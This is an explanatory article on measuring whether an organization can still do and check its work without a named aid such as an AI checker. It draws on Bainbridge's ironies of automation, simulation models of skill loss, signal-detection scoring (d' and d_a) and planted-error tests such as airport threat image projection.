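# Measuring whether an organization can still do and check its work unaided

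## What is retained capability, and how does it differ from performance?

Retained capability is what an organization could do now, to a stated standard and in a stated time, if it lost a named aid, such as a piece of software, a supplier or a contractor. Ordinary performance results do not measure this, because people produce them with the aid in place. Work on the subject comes from human factors (the study of how people work with machines), safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and, more recently, research on AI-assisted work.

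*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) describes a typical case. A team uses AI to help maintain an important software service. Staff review the changes, but an automated analysis service does much of the detailed checking. Reviewing gets faster, fewer changes require a person to find a fault unaided, and keeping every reviewer in practice seems less urgent. Then the analysis service stops, or a change to the software puts part of it outside the analysis service's validated coverage. The team's policy is to have experienced staff review the changes instead, but nothing in its ordinary records shows that they can. The stoppage doesn't force the team to find out, because code will often compile even if no scanner has checked it, and the team can go on releasing changes.

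The team's usual figures, such as the number of changes it ships and the number of faults that reach users, measure its assisted performance, meaning the quality, speed or volume of work with the usual aids in place. Production capability is the ability to do the work itself, which here means writing a sound change. Checking capability is the ability to tell whether a piece of work is correct and fit for use, whoever or whatever produced it. The team has lost a checker, so its programmers can write as much code as before, but it is unclear whether they can tell good changes from bad ones. A team that had handed its coding to an AI agent and still reviewed everything by hand would instead worry, at least at first, about whether it could still write sound changes itself.

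In education research, Salomon, Perkins and Globerson (1991) drew a similar distinction in *Partners in Cognition* between the effects *with* a technology, which occur while a person works with it, and the effects *of* it, which show when the person later works without it. They had mental benefits in mind, and an aid can raise unaided ability as well as lower it. They also asked whether ability belongs to the person or to the person and machine together. Someone who takes the second view can fairly object that an unaided score is irrelevant, as it would be for a surveyor without instruments. That objection holds while the aid stays available and trustworthy, but it is weaker where the aid can disappear and the work has to go on.

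### Four things to fix

"Are we independent?" has no answer as it stands. Independence is the ability to carry on without a named tool, supplier or contractor, and the answer depends on four choices:

- **The aid.** Losing the analysis service is a smaller loss than losing the service together with the AI assistant that reviewers use to read unfamiliar code. Some dependencies are also easy to overlook. Gan and Gan point out that a reviewer and a second AI model may both rely on the same faulty reference material, so taking away one tool does not show independence from everything else.
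- **The task.** "Reviewing changes" is too broad. Gan and Gan define capacity for one specified class of error at a time, because a reviewer who reliably spots a missing permission check may still miss a timing fault. The cause of the interruption matters too: if the service fails because the software has drifted outside its coverage, the reviewers will face unfamiliar cases.
- **The standard.** It has to cover the share of errors that reviewers must find, the share of sound changes that they may wrongly reject, and the time they have. Without a limit on wrong rejections, a team could "find" every error by rejecting everything.
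- **The length of time.** The clock runs until the aid returns, outside help arrives or newly trained people become useful. Training that begins on the day of the failure does nothing for the decisions made before it takes effect.

An answerable question for the software team might be whether its present reviewers could work without the analysis service for six weeks and still find nine in ten access-control faults, wrongly reject no more than one sound change in twenty, and decide within a working day. These figures are only an example. The same team might meet this standard for six weeks but not for six months.

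Specifying which aid is removed also makes it easier to see what remains. Gan and Gan count elementary tests and observable outcomes as evidence that needs no specialist skill. If the team can already catch the specified error often enough using such evidence, it meets the standard no matter how much its specialists' skills have declined. Retained capability is therefore what the whole arrangement can do without the named aid, and human skill is one part of that arrangement.

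### Individual skill and organizational capability

An organization can fail even if every reviewer on the team can find the relevant faults unaided. It may have too few reviewers for the number of changes, or they may lack access to the logs and test systems. The reasons the software is built as it is may never have been written down, and the person who knew them may have left. Nobody on duty may have the authority to hold back a release, or two groups may each assume that the other is checking.

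The effect of numbers alone is easy to calculate. Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, a paper by the economist Li Gan, who also co-wrote the work on verification capacity, gives the share of items that get checked as

φ = min{1, m + (1 − m) × V / (κG)}

where m is the share of checking that a machine can do at any volume, V is the human checking capacity, G is the number of items and κ is the human effort that each item takes. If m is 0.2 and the staff can cover half of the human load, the checked share is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. If the number of items then doubles, it falls to 0.4.

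Gan built the formula to show what happens when AI raises the volume of work, but it can also describe the loss of a checker. A team with m at 0.8 and staff who can cover half of the human load checks 90 percent of its changes. When the service stops, m drops to zero and the checked share drops to 50 percent, or lower if each change now takes a reviewer longer. The share drops even though no reviewer has become worse at the job. The formula also doesn't measure whether a check finds anything, so it needs a measure of skill beside it.

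A headcount can hide a shortage in one role. Gan and Gan give the example of ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, where submissions rose by 59.8 percent between 2024 and 2025. The number of reviewers more than doubled, in the first year of a rule that required authors to supply reviewers. The rule did not cover area chairs, who weigh the reviews and help to reach decisions. Their number grew by only 31.9 percent, so the average load per chair rose from 11.6 submissions to 14.1. Gan's longer series for the same conference shows about four reviews per paper every year since 2021, but the average review shrank from 507 words in 2022 to 439 in 2026, and reviewers' stated confidence fell slightly. Nobody tested whether the reviewing got worse, so these figures don't prove that it did, but they do show that we can conclude little from the number of reviewers alone.

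### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the best-known account of how an aid can weaken the people who rely on it. It is mainly about process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, which in practice means watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

Bainbridge argued that operators need practice to take over a process from automation. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with a few actions, while an inexperienced operator makes the output swing around the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so a former expert who has spent a long time watching may be a novice again. Operators also usually take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than average. She argued that diagnosis needs practice too, because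 people recall quickly what they use often and learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Classroom teaching without exercises therefore has little lasting effect. She concluded that automation takes away the routine practice that operators need when it fails. She added that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

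Monitoring an automated process is no easier. Bainbridge cited laboratory studies in which even motivated people could not keep effective visual attention on a nearly unchanging display for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log is a weak remedy, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. A harder problem is that operators cannot verify the computer's decisions as they happen, because plants install computers to make decisions faster or better than a person can. Operators can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable. In such cases, an unaided test would find little checking capability because the operators never had it, not because automation had eroded it.

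Bainbridge's argument also applies to the people and equipment an operator relies on. Calling a supervisor doesn't help if the supervisor is out of practice too, and people who have learned to work from computer displays may lose those displays in an emergency. She suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift or, failing that, simulator practice, though she noted that no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody knows about. The systems that fail least often may therefore need the most spending on operator training, because their operators get the least practice.

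The paper argues from other people's studies and reports no new measurements of skill loss. Not all of its argument applies to office work. Much of the paper concerns takeovers within seconds or minutes, and it acknowledges that people without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. A code reviewer with a day to examine a change is better placed than a control-room operator with an alarm sounding. The point that knowledge fades without use applies to both.

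Later writers have mostly extended the argument. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* revisits it through case studies in three fields and reports that the ironies remained even as technology became faster and more reliable. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, apply her idea of a solution that makes a problem worse to training, procedures and design, which suggests that training alone may not solve the problem. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply it to AI agents and warn that experts may lose skills and newcomers may never develop them. An unaided test today would record both as a shortfall in retained capability, even though the newcomers never had the skills.

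### Execution and evaluation in task descriptions

If practice matters, it helps to know which parts of the work people still do. Gan's paper divides work into *execution*, which means producing a first-pass output such as code, a draft or an estimate, and *evaluation*, which means judging whether an output is correct and fit for use. Gan had a language model score all 19,265 task statements in O\*NET, the US database of occupations, from 0 for pure evaluation to 100 for pure execution. The model did not see which occupation a task came from. In a separate run, it scored how far a current AI model could do each task to a professional standard.

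| O\*NET task | Execution score | AI-capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Compute payment schedules | 95 | 95 |
| Review manuscripts for publication | 5 | 82 |
| Clean shelves, counters and tables | 100 | 2 |
| Inspect finished dies for defects | 5 | 6 |

The manuscript row matters most for the software team. On this scoring, AI can take over much of the checking as well as the production, so an organization cannot assume that leaving the drafting to AI will keep its people in practice as checkers.

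Gan also compared the scores with human judgment. Four people independently rated a random sample of 200 statements, and the model's scores correlated at 0.81 with their average. Each time Gan left one person out, the model predicted the average of the other three better than that person did. But two people rating the same statement differed by about 24 points on average. The scores are good enough for sorting large numbers of tasks but too rough to settle a disagreement about a single task.

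A task statement describes what an occupation involves. It doesn't measure anyone's ability, so it reads the same whether the people in that occupation are sharp or out of practice. It also doesn't show how juniors and seniors divide the work, or how much checking a particular organization could do next week. The descriptions barely reflect new tools. Generative AI spread through office work between the November 2021 and May 2026 editions of O\*NET, yet occupation scores from the two editions correlate at 0.996.

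Gan's model links practice to ability by assuming that people learn to evaluate work by doing it, running into errors and finding out what a correct result requires. If that is right, a team that stops writing code will eventually run short of good reviewers, even if it keeps reviewing. Gan calls this prediction untested. Today's senior staff trained before the change, so a shortage of successors would take years to appear. In the meantime, Gan and Gan suggest that an organization record which production and checking work its people still do after a tool is introduced, and what feedback they get. These records show what opportunities people have to learn, but someone still has to find out what they can do.

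There are three kinds of methods for measuring retained capability. Tests remove the aid from one person or a whole organization and score the work done without it. Audits examine whether the organization has the people, knowledge and authority in-house to do the work or to judge a contractor's work. Comparisons set unaided results against a baseline, such as the same team's results before it adopted the tool or those of a similar group that never had it.

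## Why can good results hide a lost capability?

A team's results combine what its people contribute with what the aid contributes, and ordinary records seldom separate the two. If the aid improves faster than the people get worse, the results go up. Gan and Gan work this out for a checking team, using a model in which an organization decides again and again how much human skill to maintain. The loss comes about in four steps:

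1. People and the automated checker both supply evidence about the same piece of work. A reviewer's mild suspicion and a scanner's mild suspicion together make a stronger case for rejecting a change than either does alone.
2. A better checker leaves less for human skill to add while it works, because it already exposes most of the errors that a skilled reviewer would have caught.
3. The organization cuts practice. Checking by hand costs speed and volume, and once skill adds little, the last hours of practice no longer pay for themselves.
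4. Results improve anyway, because the better checker adds more than the lost skill takes away.

In the model, a team's skill adds less to its everyday results as the checker gets stronger. A team that finds half of all errors unaided would find 61 percent with one more unit of skill, in the model's units, a gain of 11 percentage points. The same increase in skill adds about 7 points with a weak checker running and about a tenth of a point with a strong one.

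This can happen in the model without anyone being careless. The managers foresee the loss of skill and accept it, even when the organization bears the full cost of every error it misses.

### Three simulated organizations

Gan and Gan compare what happens when the checker fails in three organizations that differ only in the quality of their checker. Before the failure, each has gone a long time without one and has settled on the practice and training that minimize its total costs, including the harm from missed errors.

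| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors found while it works | Errors found when it first fails | After 5 periods | After 10 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Medium | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Strong | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

With a better checker, an organization's ordinary results are better, but its first results without the checker are worse. People untrained in the task would find 12.6 percent of the errors, so the organization with the strong checker has little specialist skill left.

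This would barely show in its ordinary results. By the same formula, if that organization had kept as much skill as the one with the weak checker, it would have found about 99.9 percent of errors instead of 99.3 percent while its checker worked, missing one or two in 1,000 instead of seven. Somebody would have to discover those few extra misses to notice the loss. When the checker fails, the same difference in skill changes the detection rate by more than 50 percentage points.

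Figures that include outages can still hide a lost capability. Over a long simulated history of working and failed periods, the organization with the strong checker misses 8.8 percent of errors, while the one with the weak checker misses 15.0 percent. During the outages alone, the organization with the strong checker misses 41.3 percent and the other misses 23.0 percent. An annual report would correctly show that the organization with the strong checker does better on average, but not that it does worse during outages.

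All these figures are model results. Gan and Gan chose the parameters for illustration and did not estimate them from any real team. The main assumptions are:

- Reviewers wrongly reject 5 percent of sound work, with or without the checker.
- The organization loses 15 percent of its skill each period unless practice or training replaces it. A period has no fixed length.
- The checker is down for a fifth of the time in the long run, usually for several periods in a row.
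- Everyone knows when the checker has failed, and errors are no more common during an outage than at other times.
- New practice and training take effect in the next period. This is why the gap between the strongest and weakest checkers shrinks to about 6 points after ten periods.

The 21.5 percent is also a worst case, since it follows a long spell without failures. Across all the simulated outages, the same organization finds an average of 28.2 percent of errors at the start. Gan and Gan acknowledge that no existing study isolates the link between reduced practice and weaker unaided checking, so the model shows how good results could hide a loss, but not how often this happens.

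### When a tool makes skill more valuable

The argument depends on skill and the checker being substitutes, so that more of one makes the other less useful. If people mattered only after a failure, a better checker would not by itself make their skill less valuable. Some tools complement skill, making it more valuable.

In the model, a better checker can make skill more valuable only when the organization tolerates wrongly rejecting fewer than about 2.3 percent of sound items. Reviewers under such a limit need strong evidence before they reject anything. If their evidence is weak, a little more skill rarely makes it strong enough, but more skill combined with a better checker may. At a limit of 1 percent, a better checker makes skill more valuable only where the team finds between 3.9 and 28.5 percent of errors. Even under a strict limit, once the checker can find at least half of the errors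 without specialist help, improving it further reduces the incentive to keep skill.

Outside the model, a tool may produce output that only an expert can interpret. Gan and Gan suggest testing for this by checking whether people who score higher without the tool also gain more from it. With such a tool, good results are some evidence of skill, because a weak team could not have obtained them.

### What usage records leave out

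Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, argues that even detailed records of how staff use a tool can't reveal a loss of capability that good results hide. Fan calls this problem the stock–formation gap. Stock is the ability people already have and use, and formation is the process of acquiring it. The same person can be in both positions at once. For example, an experienced programmer learning an unfamiliar code library uses existing ability while still forming ability in that library.

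Fan writes Y for the immediate output, K₀ for what a person could do without the tool at the start, and K₁ for what the person can do without it after a period of use. The change in unaided ability is then

ΔK = K₁ − K₀

Usage records contain the task, a rough label for the style of use, and the output Y, but not K₀ or K₁, so collecting more of them does not show whether capability was lost. The largest source that Fan discusses, the Anthropic Economic Index, draws on more than four million conversations with an AI assistant. It classifies about 57 percent of use as augmentation (working with the AI) and 43 percent as automation (handing the task over). These labels are weak evidence of who did the thinking, because a person can click passively through hints in augmentation or closely check a finished answer in automation.

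The records also tend to come from skilled work. Fan matched usage data to 670 US occupations and found that average exposure to AI was 12 to 13 percent in occupations requiring at least a bachelor's degree and below 1 percent in those requiring little preparation. Because the study compares occupations, it doesn't show whether a given user was an expert or a beginner, which an organization worried about its next generation of reviewers would need to know.

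Fan argues that if AI were eroding skill across the population, the main measuring systems could not detect it. Fan does not claim that this is happening. Controlled studies do measure unaided ability, but they include about a thousand people at most, often students.

Adding an unaided score to the records is only a partial fix. Fan reanalyzed data on 181 university students whose AI assistant conversations and grades were both available. The students scored much higher on assignments, where they could use AI, than on supervised exams without it. But the assignments and exams also differed in format, stakes and timing, so Fan did not attribute the gap to AI.

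### Performance and learning

Fan's argument rests on a distinction between performance and learning that is much older than AI. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015), a review of the experimental evidence, defines performance as the temporary changes in behavior or knowledge observable during or just after practice. Learning is the relatively permanent change that lets a person remember something later and use it in new situations, and either can change without the other.

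An experiment by Tolman and Honzik in 1930 showed that rats can learn more about a maze than their performance reveals. They put three groups of rats in a maze every day for 17 days. One group always found food at the end, one never did, and one found food only from day 11. Until then, the third group made as many errors as the rats that never got food. Once the food appeared, its errors quickly fell to about the level of the rats that had been fed all along.

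In a 1929 study of overlearning, which means practicing beyond the point of mastery, Krueger had two groups study lists of words until they could recall every word. One group stopped there, while the other repeated the same number of trials. Both had reached a perfect score, but the group with the extra practice remembered more on tests up to 28 days later. Two teams with the same perfect record today could likewise differ in how long their ability would last without further practice.

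Some training methods even have opposite effects on performance and learning. Practicing one thing over and over usually raises scores faster than spreading the practice out, but people usually retain less. A trainer who picks the method with the best scores during the course may therefore pick one from which trainees learn less.

These experiments show that a person's score under one set of conditions can be a poor guide to what the same person could do later under another. They don't prove that AI assistance hides a loss of skill at work, because they varied rewards and practice schedules rather than taking away a tool, and many used simple tasks such as mazes and word lists.

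### The charge of circularity

Researchers in strategic management, the study of why some firms do better than others, have also disagreed about inferring capability from success. One of the field's main theories, the resource-based view, explains a firm's lasting success by its resources and capabilities. According to *The RBV*, a review of the theory's critics, the central claim is that these must be valuable, rare and hard to copy or replace, and that the firm's organization must be able to use them.

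Priem and Butler (2001), in *Is the resource-based view a useful perspective for strategic management research?*, criticized the version of the resource-based view that the management scholar Jay Barney published in 1991. They substituted Barney's definitions of value, rarity and advantage into the theory's central claim and concluded that it was true by definition. If "valuable" means that a resource makes a firm more effective, and "advantage" means being more effective than rivals, then no evidence could contradict the claim that valuable and rare resources bring advantage.

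A software team can make the same circular argument. Its manager sees that few faults reach users and infers that the reviewers are good, then credits them for the small number of faults, even though no one has examined how well they review.

Barney (2001), in *Is the Resource-Based "View" a Useful Perspective for Strategic Management Research?*, answered that one can restate any theory as a tautology, and used Michael Porter's theory of competition as an example. For Barney, the test is whether researchers can specify a theory's terms independently of the firm's performance. Priem and Butler (2001), in *Tautology in the resource-based view*, stood by the charge of tautology but noted that Barney agreed with them that something outside the theory determines what a resource is worth.

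The theory survived the dispute, and *Renewing the resource-based view* (2023) counts it among the field's biggest successes. Barney's condition also offers a practical way to avoid the circular reasoning. The manager can define reviewers' skill by something other than the number of faults that reach users, such as how many planted errors they find with the analysis service switched off. The claim that good reviewers keep faults down can then be tested and possibly found false.

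An organization that studies only its best-performing teams to learn what capability looks like can mistake anything those teams share for the cause of their success, even if weaker teams share it too. Chi (2002), in *Rethinking Rouse and Daellenbach's Rethinking*, criticized a proposed method for finding the sources of firms' success because it selected cases by their outcome and neglected observable variables.

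### Fukuyama on measuring the state

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama had to decide whether to judge governments by their results. Fukuyama (2013), in *What Is Governance?*, defines governance as a government's ability to make and enforce rules and to deliver services. He considers measures of procedure, capacity, output and autonomy, and rejects output measures such as literacy and health for three reasons:

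- Results depend on society as well as on the state. The Coleman Report on US schools in the 1960s found that pupils' results depended much more on factors such as family and friends than on what the public sector put in.
- Public services are hard to measure. The time that a case takes to reach trial tells us nothing about the quality of justice, and test scores encourage teachers to teach to the test.
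- Results leave out the methods used to get them. A police state may reduce street crime through mass arrests and torture.

Fukuyama prefers to keep the quality of the state separate from output, which that quality may help to explain. His point about society also applies to tools. A good tool can improve a team's figures without the team being any better, just as well-supported pupils can improve a school's figures without the school being any better.

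He proposes measuring capacity and autonomy instead of output. Capacity covers resources and the professional training of officials. Autonomy is the freedom to act without detailed orders from politicians, and a government can have too little or too much of it. More capable officials should have more freedom. A reviewer who can find a serious fault but isn't allowed to hold back the release has capacity without enough autonomy.

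Fukuyama also separates potential capacity from its actual use. The United States raised far more tax during the two World Wars than it usually does in peacetime. The lower peacetime level reflects a policy choice, so it understates what the state could collect if it had to. Retained capability is also a potential, and ordinary output can understate it or, when a good tool is in place, overstate it. Fukuyama leaves open how to tell actual from potential capacity.

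Rotberg (2014) objected to Fukuyama's whole approach, arguing in *Good Governance Means Performance and Results* that governance should mean the services people actually receive, and that ratings of how well a government operates are impressionistic. Washington Monthly's *Fukuyama on Measuring Governance* (2013) noted that several early responses criticized him for concentrating on governments and neglecting governance by private actors. Holt and Manning (2014) defended him from the standpoint of public administration in *Fukuyama Is Right about Measuring State Quality*.

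Rotberg has a point. Fukuyama himself concedes that good procedures may not lead to good outcomes and that a bureaucracy hired on merit can still be very poor at getting things done. An organization that counts its qualified staff and written procedures could likewise record a capability it doesn't have. Rotberg's objection applies less to an unaided test, which also scores results, but without the tool that would otherwise help produce them.

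### When results are informative

Performance data still has value. Bjork (1999) notes that objective performance measures are generally reliable in everyday experience and mislead especially during training. How much a team's results reveal about its people depends on how much the aid contributes and whether anyone knows the size of that contribution.

Results on work where the tool plays little part are close to an unaided score. Records from past outages can be useful for the same reason, but Gan and Gan warn that a system change or an unusually hard task may cause both the outage and the poor results, making the staff look less capable than they are.

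Evaluators who know a checking tool's accuracy can in principle subtract its contribution from the joint result. In Gan and Gan's model this works exactly, provided that people and the tool supply independent evidence and people make full use of what the tool reports. In practice, people may defer to the tool, or both may rely on the same faulty information. The subtraction also gets harder as the tool improves, because even large differences in people's skill then change the joint result only slightly.

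Trends in a team's results can be informative when the tool stays the same. If the tool's accuracy on fresh cases has not changed but the team's results have fallen, the cause is probably the people or the work. Poor results are also easier to interpret than good ones. A team that finds only six in ten errors with the tool is unlikely to find nine in ten without it, unless the tool has been causing its users to miss errors.

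Usage records can measure skill too, if someone builds unaided assessment into the system. Fan notes that dedicated tutoring programs have long done this by logging each step a student takes and estimating skills from the log. Fan also cites a study of 3.2 million interactions on an adaptive-learning platform. It found that after ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on problems that AI could easily solve. Their unsupervised scores rose, but their scores on supervised tests of what they remembered fell.

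## How is unaided ability tested and scored?

An unaided test gives people real or realistic work, takes away the named aid and scores what they do without it. Suppose the software team wants to know whether its reviewers could find access-control faults without the analysis service. Gan and Gan propose a procedure that would run roughly as follows:

1. Name the class of error. This test covers access-control faults only.
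2. List the information that the reviewers keep. They might keep the code, its history and the ordinary test results, and lose the service's reports, including old ones on the same code.
3. Choose cases that the reviewers have never seen and whose right answers an independent source has settled. If an interruption is likely to bring unfamiliar code, the cases should come from such code.
4. Switch off the service. To find out what it contributes, the team also needs results from the same reviewers with the service on, using other cases of equal difficulty. Dividing the cases at random is the simplest way to get two comparable sets.
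5. Set a time limit. Gan and Gan's scoring covers accuracy alone, so the team has to record late answers separately.
6. Score the verdicts on sound cases as well as on faulty ones.

Gan and Gan propose this method but have not validated it as a whole. The scoring comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists have used since at least the 1960s.

### Production tests

Somebody has to mark a programmer's work, whereas a reviewer's verdict is either right or wrong. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026), an economic model of how much human skill a firm should keep in reserve, defines skill as unaided effective throughput, the share of a standard workload that a person completes correctly in a given period without AI. Slowness, mistakes and rework all lower it.

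A single throughput figure can hide differences in speed and accuracy. Suppose the standard load is 20 small changes a week. One programmer finishes all 20, but only 12 work, while another finishes 12 that all work. Both score 0.6, but the first has left eight faulty changes for someone else to find. Testers should therefore also record speed and accuracy separately.

Singh and colleagues include throughput in a model but do not measure it. One way to measure it is a work sample, in which everyone does the same realistic tasks without the aid and markers grade the results without knowing who did them. Because the tasks are the same, the tester can compare people and repeat the test later at the same difficulty. But prepared tasks are often tidier than real work, with clear requirements and files where they should be.

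The other way is to decide at random, as each ordinary task arrives, whether the programmer may use the AI assistant. If programmers chose, they would probably do the easy tasks without it. Randomizing also makes the tasks done with and without AI alike on average, unlike the assignments and exams that Fan compared.

Random withholding will make some live work slower or worse, so it suits tasks where the team can catch and fix mistakes. It also requires that programmers not switch to another AI tool. A small number of tasks gives only a rough estimate. If 40 of 50 tasks done without AI meet the standard, the estimated success rate of 80 percent has a standard error of nearly 6 percentage points. Fifty ordinary tasks may also include none of the hard, unusual ones that matter most in an interruption.

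Some organizations already have people work without AI for reasons other than testing. Singh and colleagues list measures meant to keep people engaged in the work, including AI-free settings and rules that require workers to handle a minimum number of cases without AI before they get access to it. Marking the resulting work to a common standard would turn these measures into a production test with little extra effort.

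### Scoring a checking test

In a checking test, a reviewer can reject a faulty change (a hit) or pass it (a miss), and can reject a sound change (a false alarm) or pass it (a correct rejection). The hit rate is the share of faulty changes the reviewer rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound changes the reviewer rejects.

The hit rate alone is a poor measure of ability, because two equally able people may differ in how readily they reject work. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, explain how signal detection theory accounts for this difference. Each case gives the checker some amount of evidence of a fault. Faulty cases usually produce more evidence than sound ones, but the two ranges overlap. The checker sets a threshold and rejects any case that exceeds it. With a lower threshold,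 the checker catches more faults but also rejects more sound work.

Sensitivity, written d', measures how far apart the two kinds of case are for a given checker, wherever the threshold lies:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50 percent converts to 0, 95 percent to 1.645 and 5 percent to −1.645. People who guess have equal hit and false-alarm rates, so their d' is 0.

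In Gan and Gan's simulation, the organization with the medium checker finds 50.0 percent of errors unaided, with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. Its d' is 0 − (−1.645) = 1.645. If the same people rejected work more readily, so that their false-alarm rate rose to 20 percent, they would find 78.9 percent of errors. A manager who saw only the hit rate would think they had improved by almost 29 points, but their d' would still be 1.645.

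With the checker running, the organization finds 91.1 percent of errors at a 5 percent false-alarm rate, which gives a d' of 2.993. Subtracting one d' from the other does not give the checker's contribution, because it is the squares that add up. Two independent looks of equal quality halve the variance of the noise. They therefore multiply d' by the square root of two and double its square. The sums for this organization are:

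- With the checker: 2.993² = 8.96
- Without the checker: 1.645² = 2.71
- Contribution of the checker: 8.96 − 2.71 = 6.25

The 2.71 still includes evidence that anyone could use. Untrained people would find 12.6 percent of the errors, which corresponds to a d' of about 0.5, or 0.25 when squared. Subtracting 0.25 from 2.71 leaves 2.46 for the organization's specialist skill.

The organization can set a target in the same units. To go from finding 50 percent of faults to finding 90 percent, while rejecting one sound change in twenty, it would need a d' of z(0.90) − z(0.05) = 2.926, or 8.56 when squared. Subtracting the 0.25 that needs no training leaves 8.31 units of specialist skill, about 3.4 times what it has now.

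### How precise is one test?

A test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases measures this organization's d' with a standard error of about 0.25, by the standard approximation that Gan and Gan use. The 95 percent range is therefore about 1.2 to 2.1, which corresponds to finding 31 to 69 percent of faults at a 5 percent false-alarm rate.

Most of this uncertainty comes from the sound cases. At a 5 percent false-alarm rate, reviewers would reject about five of the 100, but they could easily reject three or eight, and that difference changes d' by almost half a point. Gan and Gan calculate that raising the number of sound cases to 400 cuts the standard error to 0.16. By the same approximation, adding 300 faulty cases instead would cut it only to about 0.22, and faulty cases are often harder to find.

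The smaller test can still show that the organization falls short of the ability it needs, because its d' squared is 2.71, the required value is 8.56, and the standard error is about 0.8. The test cannot detect the loss of 0.37 that would follow one period without practice, so measuring decline takes more cases or repeated tests. It also cannot rank individuals if ten reviewers share the cases, because each would judge only ten faulty changes and ten sound ones.

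If a reviewer rejects no sound cases, the formula gives no finite score, because z(0) is negative infinity. Testers usually avoid this by adding half a case to each count.

### The equal-variance assumption

The formula for d' assumes that the evidence from faulty cases varies as much as the evidence from sound ones. Sterchi and colleagues found that this does not hold in airport baggage screening. They had 31 professional screeners inspect 128 X-ray images, half of them with a prohibited item, and told them sometimes to decide as usual and sometimes to reject more readily. The screeners' ability had no reason to change, but their d' fell when they rejected more, possibly because some prohibited items are much harder to spot than others, which makes the evidence from bags with a prohibited item vary more. Some software faults are probably also much harder to spot than others.

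An alternative measure allows for unequal spread:

d_a = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(hit rate) − s × z(false-alarm rate)]

Here s is the spread of the evidence from sound cases divided by the spread from faulty ones. If s is 1, d_a equals d'. In a second experiment with 124 screeners, Sterchi and colleagues estimated s at 0.5. For this kind of work, they recommend calculating both d' and d_a, with s set to 0.5 for d_a.

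The choice between d' and d_a can change the conclusion. Suppose reviewers find 50 percent of faults at a 5 percent false-alarm rate, and the true value of s is 0.5. If they relax their threshold until they reject 20 percent of sound changes, they will find about 66 percent of faults, not the 79 percent that equal variance would predict. Their d' drops from 1.65 to 1.24, which looks like a loss of skill, while their d_a stays at 1.04. The sums with d' squared also depend on equal variance, so they would be wrong too.

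A team can check the assumption by asking reviewers to rate their confidence in each verdict. Sterchi and colleagues explain that each confidence level can serve as a threshold, so a six-point scale gives five pairs of hit and false-alarm rates from which to estimate s. Comparing tests with similar false-alarm rates also avoids most of the problem.

### Reading the unaided level

How far results fall when the tool is off depends on the tool as well as on the people, so reporting only that drop is not enough. The table applies Gan and Gan's formula to three teams, all with a 5 percent false-alarm rate. The first is their organization with the medium checker, and the other two are variations on it.

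| Situation | Faults found unaided | Faults found with the tool | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original team and tool | 50.0% | 91.1% | 41.1 |
| Same team, better tool | 50.0% | 99.6% | 49.6 |
| Weaker team, original tool | 33.7% | 87.3% | 53.6 |

The gap widens in both of the lower rows, but only the last team has lost any skill. Measuring the gap in squares of d' does not reveal that loss, because it isolates the tool's contribution. This gap is 6.25 in both the first and last rows, even though the square of the team's own d' has fallen from 2.71 to 1.5. A manager who wants to know whether the team could meet a standard without the tool has to look at the first column of results. The gap is the drop to expect when the tool fails.

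### Testing the tool by itself

Scoring the tool alone on the same cases helps predict how well people should do with it. If people and the tool supply independent evidence and people use all of it, the square of their joint d' should equal the sum of the squares of their separate d' values. In Gan and Gan's example, that sum is 2.71 + 6.25 = 8.96, which gives a predicted 91.1 percent of errors found.

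Suppose a real team with these separate scores found only 80 percent with the tool. The tool alone would find 80.4 percent, so the reviewers would be adding nothing. They might be deferring to the tool, or they might be catching the same faults it does. Gan and Gan point out that the shortfall measures the combined loss from overlap and deference but doesn't separate the two. A tool that reports only pass or fail will also produce some shortfall, because its output omits how suspect each item is.

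Singh and colleagues mention that some organizations have workers commit to a judgment before they consult the AI. This practice could help separate the causes. If reviewers often start with the right verdict and then change it to match a wrong one from the tool, they are deferring. If they and the tool miss the same faults from the start, the problem is overlap. However, the first verdicts may underestimate what reviewers could do alone, because people may not try as hard when they expect help.

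Joint results can also exceed the sum, which Gan and Gan take as a sign that the tool complements skill.

A tool can keep running after it has stopped detecting some of the faults in current work. Repeating the tool's own test on fresh cases can expose this silent failure. If the tool's d' fell from 2.5 to 1.5, the example team's detection rate with the tool would fall from 91 to about 72 percent, and the ordinary records would not show the drop until somebody found the missed faults. Once the team knows about the failure, it can treat it like any other interruption.

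### Planting errors in real work

Natural errors are often too rare to fill a test, so testers plant known errors in work they have already verified. Without that verification, testers would count a real fault that a reviewer found in a supposedly sound case as a false alarm. Gan and Gan note that planted errors measure only how well reviewers detect the kinds of error that testers thought to plant.

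Airports have used the method on a large scale. A threat image projection system inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. After the screener responds, the system shows whether the threat was planted and records the result. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports an average hit rate of 88 percent at one European airport. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports must retrain and pass a test before they resume work if their hit rate falls below a minimum.

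That score counts only hits, so a screener can raise it by stopping more bags. Airports could correct for this by also counting the stopped bags that aren't hits. Real threats are so rare that nearly all of those bags are false alarms, which the formula also needs.

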